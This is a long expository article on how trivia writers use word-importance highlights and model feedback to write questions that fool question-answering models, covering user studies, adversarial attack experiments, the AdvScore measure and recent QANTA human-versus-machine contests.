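The display changed every few keystrokes, and in 2023 ChatGPT, though already in wide use, responded too slowly to be included. The highlights and passages came instead from DistilBERT and T5. Sung and colleagues note that these models were comparatively strong at the time, but they were weaker than ChatGPT. If "company" was the most important word for a small model, ChatGPT might still have recognised Apple from another clue. Question writers most wanted to beat ChatGPT, but they could only find out from a leaderboard, after they had finished writing, whether their questions had fooled it.

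### How people misread coloured text

Even when the colours represent the scores exactly, readers may not interpret them as intended. Schuff and colleagues tested this with 50 crowdworkers, who each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews. They were asked to imagine a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative, with redder words influencing its decision more. They then rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of colour from that of other features.

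Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did understand the basic message. But several features that should have made no difference also had an effect:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again. The initial rise may come from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
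- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, apparently because people would have used those words to judge the review themselves.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the other colours in the sentence, as well as on the colour itself.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

The workers' comments help explain some of these effects. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why it would matter. Readers may therefore discount a faithful highlight because it looks absurd. Other workers treated very pale colours as no colour at all.

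A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. Capitalised words also got higher ratings. In a third experiment, which used real integrated gradients instead of random scores, word length again affected the ratings.

The third experiment also tested two remedies on 60 people. One replaced the colours with a bar chart, in which every word's bar has the same width and only the height varies. This removed the effect of word length, as one would expect if the coloured area had caused it. But most of the other effects remained, including that of a word's rank within the sentence. The other remedy adjusted the colours to counteract the errors measured in the first experiment, making a word paler if people were likely to overrate it. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time, but it replaced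 the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting.

Bar charts suit a reader who wants to compare two words closely, but they take up space, and a long paragraph with a bar for every word would be hard to read.

The colour of a neighbouring word also affects how important a word looks. Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar study with Wikipedia sentences and 100 crowdworkers to find out, for example, whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" looks. With random colours, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left had a stronger colour and the two formed a phrase, but less important if the stronger neighbour was unrelated. With real scores, however, the word to the right had more influence within a phrase. The exact direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neighbours mattered in both experiments. This is another reason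 to score and colour a name like "Un Bel Di" as one unit.

These studies asked laypeople how important words were in sentences much shorter than a Quizbowl paragraph. They don't show how often such misreadings lead to bad decisions, and experienced question writers may misread highlights less often.

### Inspecting a prompt

Prompts for language models can run to thousands of tokens, which makes word-by-word colours tiring to read. Sequence Salience, an open-source tool from Google, lets the user choose larger units. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe how it works:

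1. The user enters a prompt and the model writes a response.
2. The user selects part of the response, such as a word or a sentence.
3. The tool computes a gradient-based score for every earlier token. The user can choose between the gradient score and the length of the gradient.
4. It adds up the scores within each word, sentence, line or paragraph and colours these units, with darker purple for higher totals.
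5. The user edits the prompt and runs it again.

In one illustration, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes, using a prompt with three worked examples. When the developer tests it on a customer who can't eat eggs, the model recommends quiche Lorraine as "worth trying". The developer selects this recommendation, and the tool strongly highlights a line from one of the examples, stating that onion soup contains onions, which the customer in that example dislikes. This line is correct, but the next one reads "You have to try it." The developer realises that this is probably a copying error and fixes it. The highlight led to the right part of the prompt, but the developer had to read the surrounding text to find the mistake.

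The tool also has a control for colour intensity, which can emphasise the strongest units or bring out differences when scores are spread evenly. However, adding up scores introduces its own bias towards long units. A paragraph of 60 tokens scoring 0.01 each totals 0.60, while a three-token name scoring 0.15 per token totals only 0.45. Long units also cover more of the screen. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that this can make them look more important than they are, but say it did not seem to be a major issue in the cases they tried. That is weaker evidence than the experiments on word length, so a user should check a large highlighted paragraph again sentence by sentence or word by word.

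Newer tools put highlights alongside other kinds of explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a model whose prompt tokens can be shaded using integrated gradients, next to similar passages from the training data and a list of the internal concepts that contributed most to the output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that plots scores for input tokens against output tokens and uses a second AI model to describe the main patterns in words. A checking system then compares each statement with the underlying scores. Between 87% and 92% of the statements about these plots passed, depending on the scoring method. Statements that pass match the scores, but the scores themselves may be unfaithful to the model.

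Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA. They answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, but their median rating for the token-score plot's ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study. Some found such plots confusing and preferred displays they could explore. A grid of tokens is harder to read than coloured text, so this result may not apply to ordinary highlights.

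## How question writers use highlights to rewrite questions

A writer who sees "Un Bel Di" highlighted still has to decide how to replace it. Wallace and colleagues have the most detailed record of such decisions, because their tool saved each question's edit history.

Wallace and colleagues recruited people who write questions for Quizbowl tournaments. These writers know a lot of trivia and are used to making questions difficult but fair. The standard tournament format also helped because it requires clean grammar and an easy final clue, so writers had to defeat the model through the content of their clues rather than typos. Wallace and colleagues offered prizes for questions used in live matches between people and computers, and 115 writers produced 1,213 questions.

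Question writers worked in two rounds. In the first, all of them wrote against the search engine, which chose among 11,000 possible answers. In the second, writers worked against either the search engine or the neural model, both of which now had 25,000 possible answers and about 110,000 past questions to learn from. Over the two rounds, writers produced 807 questions against the search engine and 406 against the neural model.

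For a popular answer such as Australia or the Suez Canal, writers struggle to find an easy final clue that no earlier question has used. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected the models to answer many questions correctly by the end, and an edit could succeed just by delaying the model's correct answer.

### Rewriting a question about Brahms

Wallace and colleagues explain how an author might use the tool with a question whose answer is Johannes Brahms:

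1. The author begins with a clue about Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed this composer the pieces behind his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The model can already answer correctly after the word "composer".
2. The author sees that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and replaces it with his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The new version also names the theme, "Chorale St. Antoni", and adds that Ignaz Pleyel could have written it. The model now guesses Frédéric Chopin.
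3. The author adds a sentence saying that the composer turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" while spending the summer in Tutzing. The model answers correctly at "Variations on a Theme".
4. The author gives the title in the original German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the model no longer gets the answer.

The German title is only slightly harder for human players, because most of its words resemble the English ones. But a program that matches exact words finds only "Haydn" in both titles. This edit exploits a gap in the model's vocabulary and would probably not work on a current language model trained on text in many languages. Replacing Pohl's name with his job is a more general technique, since the model then has to identify the archivist before it can use the clue.

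Liu gives a longer example of the same technique. A question on Aaron Copland might say that he wrote the music for the opera *The Tender Land*. Liu's harder version says that James Agee's book on Southern sharecroppers inspired a 1954 opera by this composer. To use this clue, a model has to identify the book, connect it to the opera, and name the opera's composer.

### Two successful edits and a failure

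In the edit logs, one author writing against the search engine drafted a question asking for the shapes made by passing a plane through a "namesake solid". The draft mentioned the hyperbola, the ellipse and the parabola, and the search engine correctly answered "conic section". The tool highlighted "plane" and the names of the three curves. The author replaced the phrase containing "ellipse" and "parabola" with a clue about the formula one-third pi r squared times height. The search engine then answered "sphere".

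This edit did what the author wanted but also introduced a mistake. The new clue describes the formula for the volume of a cone as an area. The tool could show an author that an edit had changed the model's guess, but not that it had made a clue wrong.

In another case, Wallace and colleagues plotted the question's length and the model's buzz position as the question writer worked. The writer first deleted the opening sentence, which made the question easier for the model. The writer then noticed that "molecules" was highlighted and replaced it with "species", and the model failed. Chemists also use "species" for molecules and ions, so the clue may well have kept its meaning for a human player while pointing the model toward biology. Wallace and colleagues identify the model as the search engine in their text but as the neural model in the plot's caption.

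The highlights didn't always lead to a successful edit. One writer was trying to write a question about the politician Huey Long that the neural model would get wrong. The draft said that as a senator Long had supported Paraguay in the Chaco War, believing that Standard Oil backed Bolivia, and that Milo Reno and Charles Coughlin had endorsed his campaign. The writer cut the clue about the war, then replaced Coughlin's name with "a Catholic priest and radio show host", but the model still answered Huey Long after each edit. After several more changes to highlighted words, the writer gave up and submitted the question.

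Redundant clues may explain this failure. If "Milo Reno" and the rest of the paragraph were enough to identify Long, removing any one highlighted clue would have made little difference. The highlights show which words matter most in the current draft, but not how many of them the writer must remove to change the answer.

Wallace and colleagues write that editing highlighted words directly "often" fooled the model, but they don't say how often. They also classified the tactics in a random sample of 100 questions and found that the most common, paraphrasing a familiar clue, appeared in 38%. Highlights are well suited to this tactic because they show which phrase to reword. Another 26% used clues that the models had never seen, which highlights help with less because they can only mark words already in the draft.

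### What the writers found useful

Wallace and colleagues interviewed question writers who attended the live matches. Several agreed that the tool was most useful for finding overused clues. One had used clues without realising how common they were. For example, this writer's question on the Congress of Vienna mentioned Kraków becoming a free city, a clue the model recognised immediately. Finding such clues is useful to experienced writers even if they don't care about beating a computer, because overused clues also make a question worse for people.

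Jordan Brownstein, a national Quizbowl champion, thought the computer was better at questions that referred directly to battles or poetry. He also thought differences in style between writers made questions harder for computers. According to Wallace and colleagues, question writers could read existing clues in the evidence panel, which encouraged them to word their own clues differently.

These comments don't show that the highlights themselves helped. The writer of the Congress of Vienna question could have found the stock clue by watching the model's guesses, since the correct answer appeared as soon as the clue did. The Brahms example also depends heavily on seeing when the model answers. The highlights may have saved writers some trial and error by showing which words to change, but writers could also have found those words by deleting phrases and watching the guesses.

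Wallace and colleagues' results cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the model's guesses, because all 115 question writers saw both. Measuring the effect of the highlights would have required a group that saw only the guesses. Liu tested his later tool without comparing it with anything else, so the same question remains open.

### Phrases built from high-scoring words

Mudrakarta and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They compared attacks based on words with high importance scores with similar attacks based on words with low scores, though they did not compare groups of writers.

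The researchers first examined the model that answers questions about images, which was right 61.1% of the time. They used integrated gradients to score the words in a large set of questions, then counted which words most often scored highest. The top six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy, but it kept 44% of that accuracy with no words at all.

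The researchers then wrote short phrases that contained such generic words but did not change what a question meant. They put each phrase in front of every question, as in "in not many words, what color is the bus?" For comparison, they did the same with equally empty phrases made from words scored as unimportant.

| Phrase added before the question | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No phrase | 61.1% |
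| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three phrases with high-scoring words, combined | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three phrases without them, combined | 46.9% |

In the combined rows, a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right with each of the three phrases.

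Length may explain some of the difference, because the phrases with high-scoring words are longer on average, and any long phrase might confuse the model. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first hurt the model's performance much more. The model therefore seems to have been unusually sensitive to the high-scoring words.

The researchers also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that consistently had low scores, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A question writer could easily waste time on such a change, because it alters what the question means to a person but often leaves the model's answer the same.

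The second target answered questions about tables. It turned each question into a short series of operations, such as finding the lowest score and printing the name next to it, and was right 33.5% of the time. The importance scores showed which words triggered which operations; "not", for example, could trigger "next", "last" or "min". Mudrakarta and colleagues built four phrases from such trigger words, including "if its all the same" and "one way or another", and placed each one before or after the question. Accuracy fell to between 10.0% and 23.5%, depending on the phrase and its position. With the control phrases "please answer" and "do you know", accuracy stayed between 29.5% and 32.3%.

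Combining all four trigger phrases reduced accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for the two controls. The unequal numbers of phrases exaggerate the difference somewhat, but each trigger phrase on its own still reduced accuracy more than either control.

The scores also revealed weaknesses that a writer would be unlikely to guess. In the question "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and the model answered incorrectly when the researchers deleted "at". In "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" triggered the operation "first", and the model answered correctly only because the table listed countries by rank. On tables altered to test for such shortcuts, the model's accuracy fell to 23%.

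The third target was a model that found answers in passages. In 2017, Jia and Liang had published a way to fool such models by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles an answer to the question but doesn't change the correct answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of these attacks, of which 508 had succeeded. When the added sentence left out a noun or adjective that had a high score in the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest.

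One question was about who was Count of Melfi. Adding the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" to the passage did not make the model answer incorrectly, but changing "Bracco" to "Melfi" did. The word "Melfi" had a high score in the question, so the model was probably choosing its answer from a sentence that contained that word.

The passage results are weaker evidence than the prefix results, because a sentence that repeats more of the question's key words also looks more like a real answer and might fool a model regardless of the scores.

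Mudrakarta and colleagues show that an attacker can use importance scores. But they combined scores from many questions and added phrases that no Quizbowl editor would accept, and they concede that such attacks may seem unrealistic. A writer improving a single question has a harder job and must also avoid making the question strange.

### Editing with and without highlights

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, ran the comparison that the Quizbowl experiment lacked, but with hotel reviews instead of trivia questions. They asked 173 crowdworkers to edit reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. The workers' goal was to make the model less confident, and if possible reverse its classification, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not invent a complaint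 about the staff.

Participants had three minutes to edit each review. They all saw the model's prediction and confidence update as they edited, but only some groups saw highlights, so any difference between the groups should come from the highlights. Each participant edited 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, and the highlights appeared only during practice.

The table shows how often participants reversed the classification made by BERT, a neural language model.

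| Help during practice | Reversed during practice | Reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a simple imitation of BERT | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 typical words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped people during practice, while they could see the highlights, but the size of the benefit is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 16.9 percentage points). The benefit disappeared in the test. That would matter if the goal were to teach people how the model works, but a question writer can normally keep the highlights on screen, so the practice results are more relevant.

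LIME did not help, even though people followed its highlights closely. The first word that participants replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words 67% of the time with LIME and 51% of the time with integrated gradients. Yet changing the words that LIME highlighted reduced the model's confidence less. People evidently tend to edit the highlighted words, so a poor scoring method can lead them to edit the wrong ones.

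The most useful highlights came from a simple model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. This model gives each word the same weight in every review. Participants did best when they also had a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each classification. Knowing the general patterns in BERT's predictions seems to have been more useful than knowing exactly which words mattered in one review. This fits with the interviews, in which Quizbowl writers most valued learning which clues were overused. Mudrakarta and colleagues also found their trigger words by looking for patterns across many questions.

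The results may not carry over to trivia. People can barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones (they are right about 60% of the time), so the participants had little idea which words to change. A Quizbowl writer already suspects that "Un Bel Di" is a giveaway and may gain less from seeing it highlighted.

Other experiments have tested editing tools that combine highlights with other features or don't use highlights at all. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors trying to fool a text classifier took an average of 26 minutes per successful example with a tool for substituting words and 44 minutes without it. *RECAST* (2021) presents a tool that highlights the words behind a toxicity score and suggests milder alternatives. In two large user evaluations, it was highly effective at helping people lower the score. But people who chose a suggested replacement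 may have benefited from the suggestion and not the highlight.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment in which some question writers tried to fool a model and others wrote without one. Models trained on the first group's questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied set of ordinary ones. The experiment measured the effect of writing against a model, not the effect of seeing highlights.

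People also use highlights to rewrite prompts. In a study of the tool *PromptExp* (2024), participants shortened prompts by deleting words with low importance scores, whereas trivia writers change the words with high scores. In 16 of 20 cases, participants agreed or strongly agreed that the tool could help them shorten prompts. These ratings don't measure how much the tool improved the shortened prompts.

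### The 2023 competition and vague questions

For their 2023 writing competition, Sung and colleagues asked for questions shorter than the paragraphs used in Quizbowl. Twelve teams from the trivia community and colleges wrote 399 questions in total, and each team had to cover subjects ranging from art and science to lifestyle and sport. A later paper by Sung and colleagues also gives the total as 399 but attributes the questions to five expert writers.

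Beating the models had become harder, and some writers resorted to questions that were difficult only because they were unclear. One question asked for a video game film starring Chris Pratt and Jack Black, featuring one of the "most popular" and "well-known" icons in video games. The organisers rejected such wording because popularity is a matter of opinion. Another question asked about a song from 1987 with a line that rhymes with "ketchup", although many songs might fit.

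Other questions were misleading as well as vague. One was about the US state that is the easternmost, has more than three times as many lakes as people, and is known for good salmon. The intended answer was Alaska. Most people would think of Maine as the easternmost state, although Alaska can be called the easternmost by longitude because part of it lies across the 180th meridian. "Good salmon" is again a matter of opinion.

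The interface showed the same "Fooled This Machine" tag whether the model had failed to connect two clues or the question had several reasonable answers. A writer who responded only to this tag would have had a reason to make questions vaguer.

Sung and colleagues judged 57% of the questions by trivia writers acceptable, compared with 38% of those by college students. Both groups used the same interface, so the gap presumably comes from what the trivia writers already knew about writing a fair question.

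Question writers can repair some vague questions. For example, Sung and colleagues note that a question asking for Christopher Columbus's most famous ship could reasonably have more than one answer. They suggest asking instead which of his ships was stripped of its timbers to build a fort called La Navidad in northern Haiti. The new version is probably harder for both people and computers, but it has only one answer.

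The 2023 competition didn't settle whether explanations help writers, because it again had no comparison group without them. In designing the interface, Sung and colleagues drew on *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022), which found that people and AI together fooled models more effectively than either did alone. But those results were preliminary, and You and Lowd had not yet completed a full user study.

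Sung and colleagues tried to measure how useful the retrieved passages were, using ChatGPT as a stand-in for a person. They gave it each question with a passage from one of the two search systems and asked it to answer the question and say whether the passage helped. A passage scored 2 if ChatGPT called it helpful but answered wrongly, 1 if ChatGPT called it helpful and answered correctly, and 0 if ChatGPT called it unhelpful and answered wrongly. Passages from the system that compares meanings averaged 0.32, against 0.22 for the one that matches words. The scores show which passages ChatGPT found misleading or useful, but they provide very little evidence about whether reading the passages helped an author write a better question.

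The organisers relied on people to remove the bad questions. Before the competition, they had tried using crowdworkers, who often wrote ambiguous questions such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?" They therefore recruited experienced trivia writers, had an editor check the submissions, and let contestants flag problems during play. They also based the prizes of $500, $250 and $100 on a score that rewarded questions people could answer and models could not, with a penalty when expert players' results varied widely. After editing and filtering, 182 of the 399 questions remained.

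## What the rewritten questions showed about the models

A question can fool a model just because it is a bad question, so Wallace and colleagues tested some of the rewritten questions on people. They mixed 60 of them with 60 ordinary questions on the same subjects from a national high school championship, and read them aloud to intermediate and expert players.

The players were right 89.7% of the time on the rewritten questions and 84.2% of the time on the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also answered the rewritten questions earlier, after hearing 58.4% of the text on average instead of 71.7% (p = 0.0047). So the rewritten questions were no harder for people, and may have been easier. This test covered only a small part of the set, but the other questions had passed the same checks. Players at a later and much larger event also found rewritten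 questions about as hard as ordinary ones.

### How much worse the models did

The clearest evidence comes from the classifier that averages word vectors, because nobody had written questions to make it fail. On complete questions, its accuracy fell from 54.1% on the ordinary set to 32.4% on the first round of rewritten questions, which the question writers had designed to make the search engine fail. The search engine and the recurrent network also did much worse.

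The models got only about 10% of answers right from the first quarter of a question, whether or not it had been rewritten. In the middle third, accuracy rose much more slowly on the rewritten questions. The gap matters most there because that is when players buzz most often.

Wallace and colleagues found little support for two simple explanations: that the question writers had picked obscure answers, and that the rewritten questions used unfamiliar words. The answers had appeared in an average of 14.9 past questions, not far below the 16.9 for ordinary questions. In the rewritten questions, 40% of the words had appeared in past questions with the same answer, compared with 37% for ordinary questions. Pairs of neighbouring words also overlapped slightly more. The main difference between the rewritten and ordinary questions was in the names.

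### Why some questions fooled every model

In the second round, questions written against the search engine again fooled both neural models. Questions written against the recurrent network were also hard for the neural models but had little effect on the search engine.

Wallace and colleagues measured how many of the names in a question had appeared in past questions with the same answer. The overlap was 0.46 for ordinary questions, 0.44 for those written to stump the network, and only 0.35 for those written to stump the search engine. So writers mostly kept the familiar names when working against the network but replaced or dropped many of them when working against the search engine.

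This fits the edits that each kind of highlight encouraged. When the search engine's highlighter marked a rare name such as "Sharpless", an author would probably describe the consul instead of naming him. A neural model also uses the name, so removing it makes the question harder for every system. The network's gradient scores could highlight any word the network happened to be sensitive to. Rephrasing that part of the question might make the network answer wrongly, but the search engine could still find the answer from the remaining names.

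A question on Tiananmen Square shows how fragile the network was. It could answer correctly from a clue about the *World Economic Herald*, a Chinese newspaper. The question writer then added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao, and the network no longer buzzed on the newspaper clue. Additions like this rarely affect the search engine, because it largely ignores clues missing from its data.

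Working against the search engine, the simpler system, was more useful for question writers because the resulting questions were also hard for other models. But the search engine and the network differed both in how they answered and in how the tool highlighted words for them, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the highlights.

### The live matches

The rewritten questions were also hard for a stronger system that the question writers had never seen. Studio Ousia's Quizbowl program combined a neural classifier, a search engine and a database of facts about people, places and things. In 2017 it beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. In a match of 40 questions written against the search engine, a human team of similar strength beat it 300–30. According to QANTA's *Competitions*, a history by the organisers of these contests, the question-writing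 competition took place in June 2018.

One match is weak evidence by itself, since the players were different and luck matters over 40 questions. But the system's accuracy during the questions supports the same conclusion. On ordinary questions, it did well in the first half, where the clues are hard for people but often easy to look up. It lost this advantage on the rewritten questions. Human players improved quickly in the second half of both kinds of question.

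At a second event, seven human teams faced search-based and neural models on more than 400 questions written to stump the recurrent network. The teams ranged from high school players to *Jeopardy!* champions. Some of the weaker teams had close games, but the humans won every match.

### What made the questions hard

The table lists all the tactics that Wallace and colleagues found in their sample of 100 questions. Some questions used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

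| Tactic | What the question required or did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reworded a clue from past questions | 38% |
| Novel clue | Used a fact missing from the models' data | 26% |
| Multi-step reasoning | Required several links between people, places or things | 25% |
| Combining seen clues | Required connecting facts from different past questions | 15% |
| Misleading answer type | Suggested the wrong kind of answer, such as an actor instead of a president | 7% |
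| Logic and calculation | Required arithmetic or a logical operation | 5% |

Some of the paraphrases were quite simple. The recurrent network correctly answered "suicide" when a past question described it as "the taking of one's own life". When a question writer instead asked for a "self-inflicted method of death", the network answered Arthur Miller, perhaps because Miller wrote *Death of a Salesman*.

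One question that required multi-step reasoning was about a man with a building dedicated to him, where the "I Have A Dream" speech took place. The model answered Martin Luther King Jr., who gave the speech. The correct answer was Abraham Lincoln, since the building is the Lincoln Memorial. The model responded to the most distinctive phrase in the clue but not to how the clue used it.

One would expect the failure to recognise a rewording to disappear sooner than the failure to follow a chain of facts, because a model that has learned from much more text will recognise "self-inflicted death" in almost any wording. Following a chain of facts is harder, and mistakes like the one about Lincoln were still common several years later.

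### How AdvScore works

A question that was hard for models in 2019 may be easy for newer ones. Sung and colleagues designed a measure called AdvScore to track whether a set of questions is still harder for models than for people.

Comparing the percentages of people and models who answer correctly is not enough, because a low percentage can have different causes. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear, while "What is a capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the country or the US state. AdvScore therefore uses item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. The method assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

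p = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(β − θ)])

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is the question's discrimination, which determines how quickly the probability rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. If γ is close to zero, it stays near 0.5 for everyone, because skill hardly helps. A program finds the values of β, θ and γ that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers. AdvScore then combines three quantities for each question:

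1. The margin, μ, is the gap between skilled people and skilled models. For the people, the method takes everyone with above-average skill, averages their skill levels, and calculates the probability that someone at this average would answer correctly. It does the same for the models and subtracts the second probability from the first.
2. The disagreement, δ, is meant to catch unclear questions. It measures how far the probabilities for expert players typically lie from the experts' average.
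3. The discrimination bonus, κ, rewards questions that separate strong players from weak ones. It starts from γ²p(1 − p), which measures how much an answer reveals about a player of a given skill. Adding this up over all skill levels gives exactly γ, so the definition reduces to κ = 1 − exp(−γ).

The formula for the score is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

A positive score means the question favours people, and a negative score means it favours models. The bonus can at most double the score.

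One question in AdvQA, the dataset from the 2023 writing competition, asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. The answer is Vladimir Putin, but GPT-4 answered "Russia", one step too early. Sung and colleagues give the question a margin of 0.16 and a κ of 0.80, though they also list the margin as 0.19 elsewhere in the paper. A κ of 0.80 implies a γ of about 1.61. To see where the margin could come from, suppose that the question's difficulty is 0, the skilled people's average skill is 0.50, and the skilled models' is 0.08. These made-up values give probabilities of 0.69 for people and 0.53 for models, which differ by 0.16. If δ is 0.08, the average for AdvQA, the question's score is

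0.16 / 1.08 × 1.80 = 0.27

The discount for disagreement has little effect. Because δ can't exceed 0.5, the discount can reduce a score by at most a third, and a typical δ of 0.08 reduces it by only 7%. The discount also depends on the probabilities from the fitted formula. When a question is ambiguous, with γ near zero, these probabilities are about 0.5 for every expert, so δ is close to zero. The question still gets a low score, but only because its margin is also near zero.

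Another AdvQA question asks for the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. People were right 66.7% of the time and models 8.3%, yet the question scored only 0.188. The low score comes mostly from the response model's estimate of the gap between people and models. Working backwards through the formula puts this margin at about 0.11, far below the raw gap of 0.58. Sung and colleagues attribute the low score to disagreement among experts, since the painted sky has several colours, but the question's δ of 0.106 reduces the score by less than 10%.

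### Scores for four sets of questions

Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for AdvQA, for the 2019 questions, and for two other sets designed to be hard for models, Bamboogle and FM2. Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that combine two facts, and FM2 contains claims to be judged true or false.

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discrimination (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
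| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 2019 Quizbowl questions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The paper's text gives the 2019 questions a margin of 0.13, but its results table gives 0.09, which fits the final score much better. AdvQA's margin is almost twice that of the 2019 questions, and its higher discrimination widens the gap between the final scores.

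The researchers also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding new models as they came out. The 2019 questions had the highest score in 2020, but it fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least and was the highest in 2024. This comparison favours AdvQA somewhat, because its questions were written in 2023, when several of the models already existed. A positive score doesn't mean that people beat the best model, since the margin uses the average of all the above-average models.

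The 2023 questions were often hard for people too. In an earlier analysis by Sung and colleagues, 39% were hard only for machines, 36% for both machines and people, and 13% only for people, while 11% were easy for both.

The same analysis looked at whether questions written with feedback from weaker systems also fooled ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Dense Passage Retrieval, one of the search systems in the writing tool, both failed on 65% of the questions, and ChatGPT alone failed on another 1%. Sung and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions' difficulty carried over to the stronger model. But Dense Passage Retrieval failed on 97% of all the questions, so nearly any question ChatGPT got wrong would have counted as a shared failure. Testing ChatGPT on similar questions written without the tool would have been more informative.

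By 2023, most of the questions that survived editing depended on reasoning. Of the 182 in AdvQA, 57 required combining known clues and 50 required several steps. One question asks which play results from taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Barnard and Smith belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of women's colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*.

### GRACE and the newer language models

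GPT-4 did far better on the 2019 questions than the models of that time. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was right 80% of the time after only 60% of the clues. The averaging classifier had answered 32.4% of the first round of these questions correctly with all the clues. The questions had been online for years and could have been in GPT-4's training data, so some of the improvement may come from memory, but either way they were no longer a hard test for a leading model.

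GRACE is a replacement set of 243 Quizbowl questions. The question writers used a tool that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence and marked the point where the model would buzz. They tried to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence. The tool gave feedback on whole sentences, so the writers had to work out for themselves which words had revealed the answer.

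The new questions were much harder for GPT-4, which answered 31% correctly after 60% of the clues and 52% by the end. GPT-4o answered 54% correctly by the end. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

The models' mistakes resembled those of 2019. They did best when a question contained a name closely tied to the answer, even an obscure one, such as the neighbourhood of Midwood in a question about Brooklyn. They had more trouble with descriptions, as in a question that described Maurice Ravel's music without naming the pieces. When a question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", the same kind of mistake as answering King instead of Lincoln.

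The researchers also held 93 live matches with 17 human teams, 55 of them between people and a model. The best quarter of the human teams gave correct answers at more than twice the peak rate of the best model. Differences in knowledge explained only part of this gap. For most of a question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to know the answer than the lower three quarters of players in a separate survey. But people were better at judging when they knew enough to buzz, while the models often buzzed with wrong answers and held back correct ones.

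### The 2025 and 2026 contests

QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity") has continued to hold trivia contests for people and machines. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question whose answer was Clara Schumann, with clues about rhythms and themes in her music. People tended to wait for more clues, while AI systems confidently guessed Franz Liszt or Frédéric Chopin.

For the 2026 contest, QANTA asked writers for questions that were hard for AI but fair to experts, and its writing tool let them test computer systems on their drafts. On the QANTA leaderboard, a system gains 1 point for buzzing correctly before the human player and loses half a point for a wrong buzz. The best entry averaged 0.246 points per question, out of a possible 1 for a system that beat people to every answer.

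Under these rules, and ignoring the human opponent, a buzz gains points on average when its chance of being correct is above one third, since 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 0. Das and Provath's system, which had the highest overall score, buzzed only when the model's stated confidence was at least 90%, because guesses with a stated confidence of 80% to 85% often changed when more clues arrived. More than a quarter of its buzzes in the contest were still wrong, so the model was overconfident even at this threshold.

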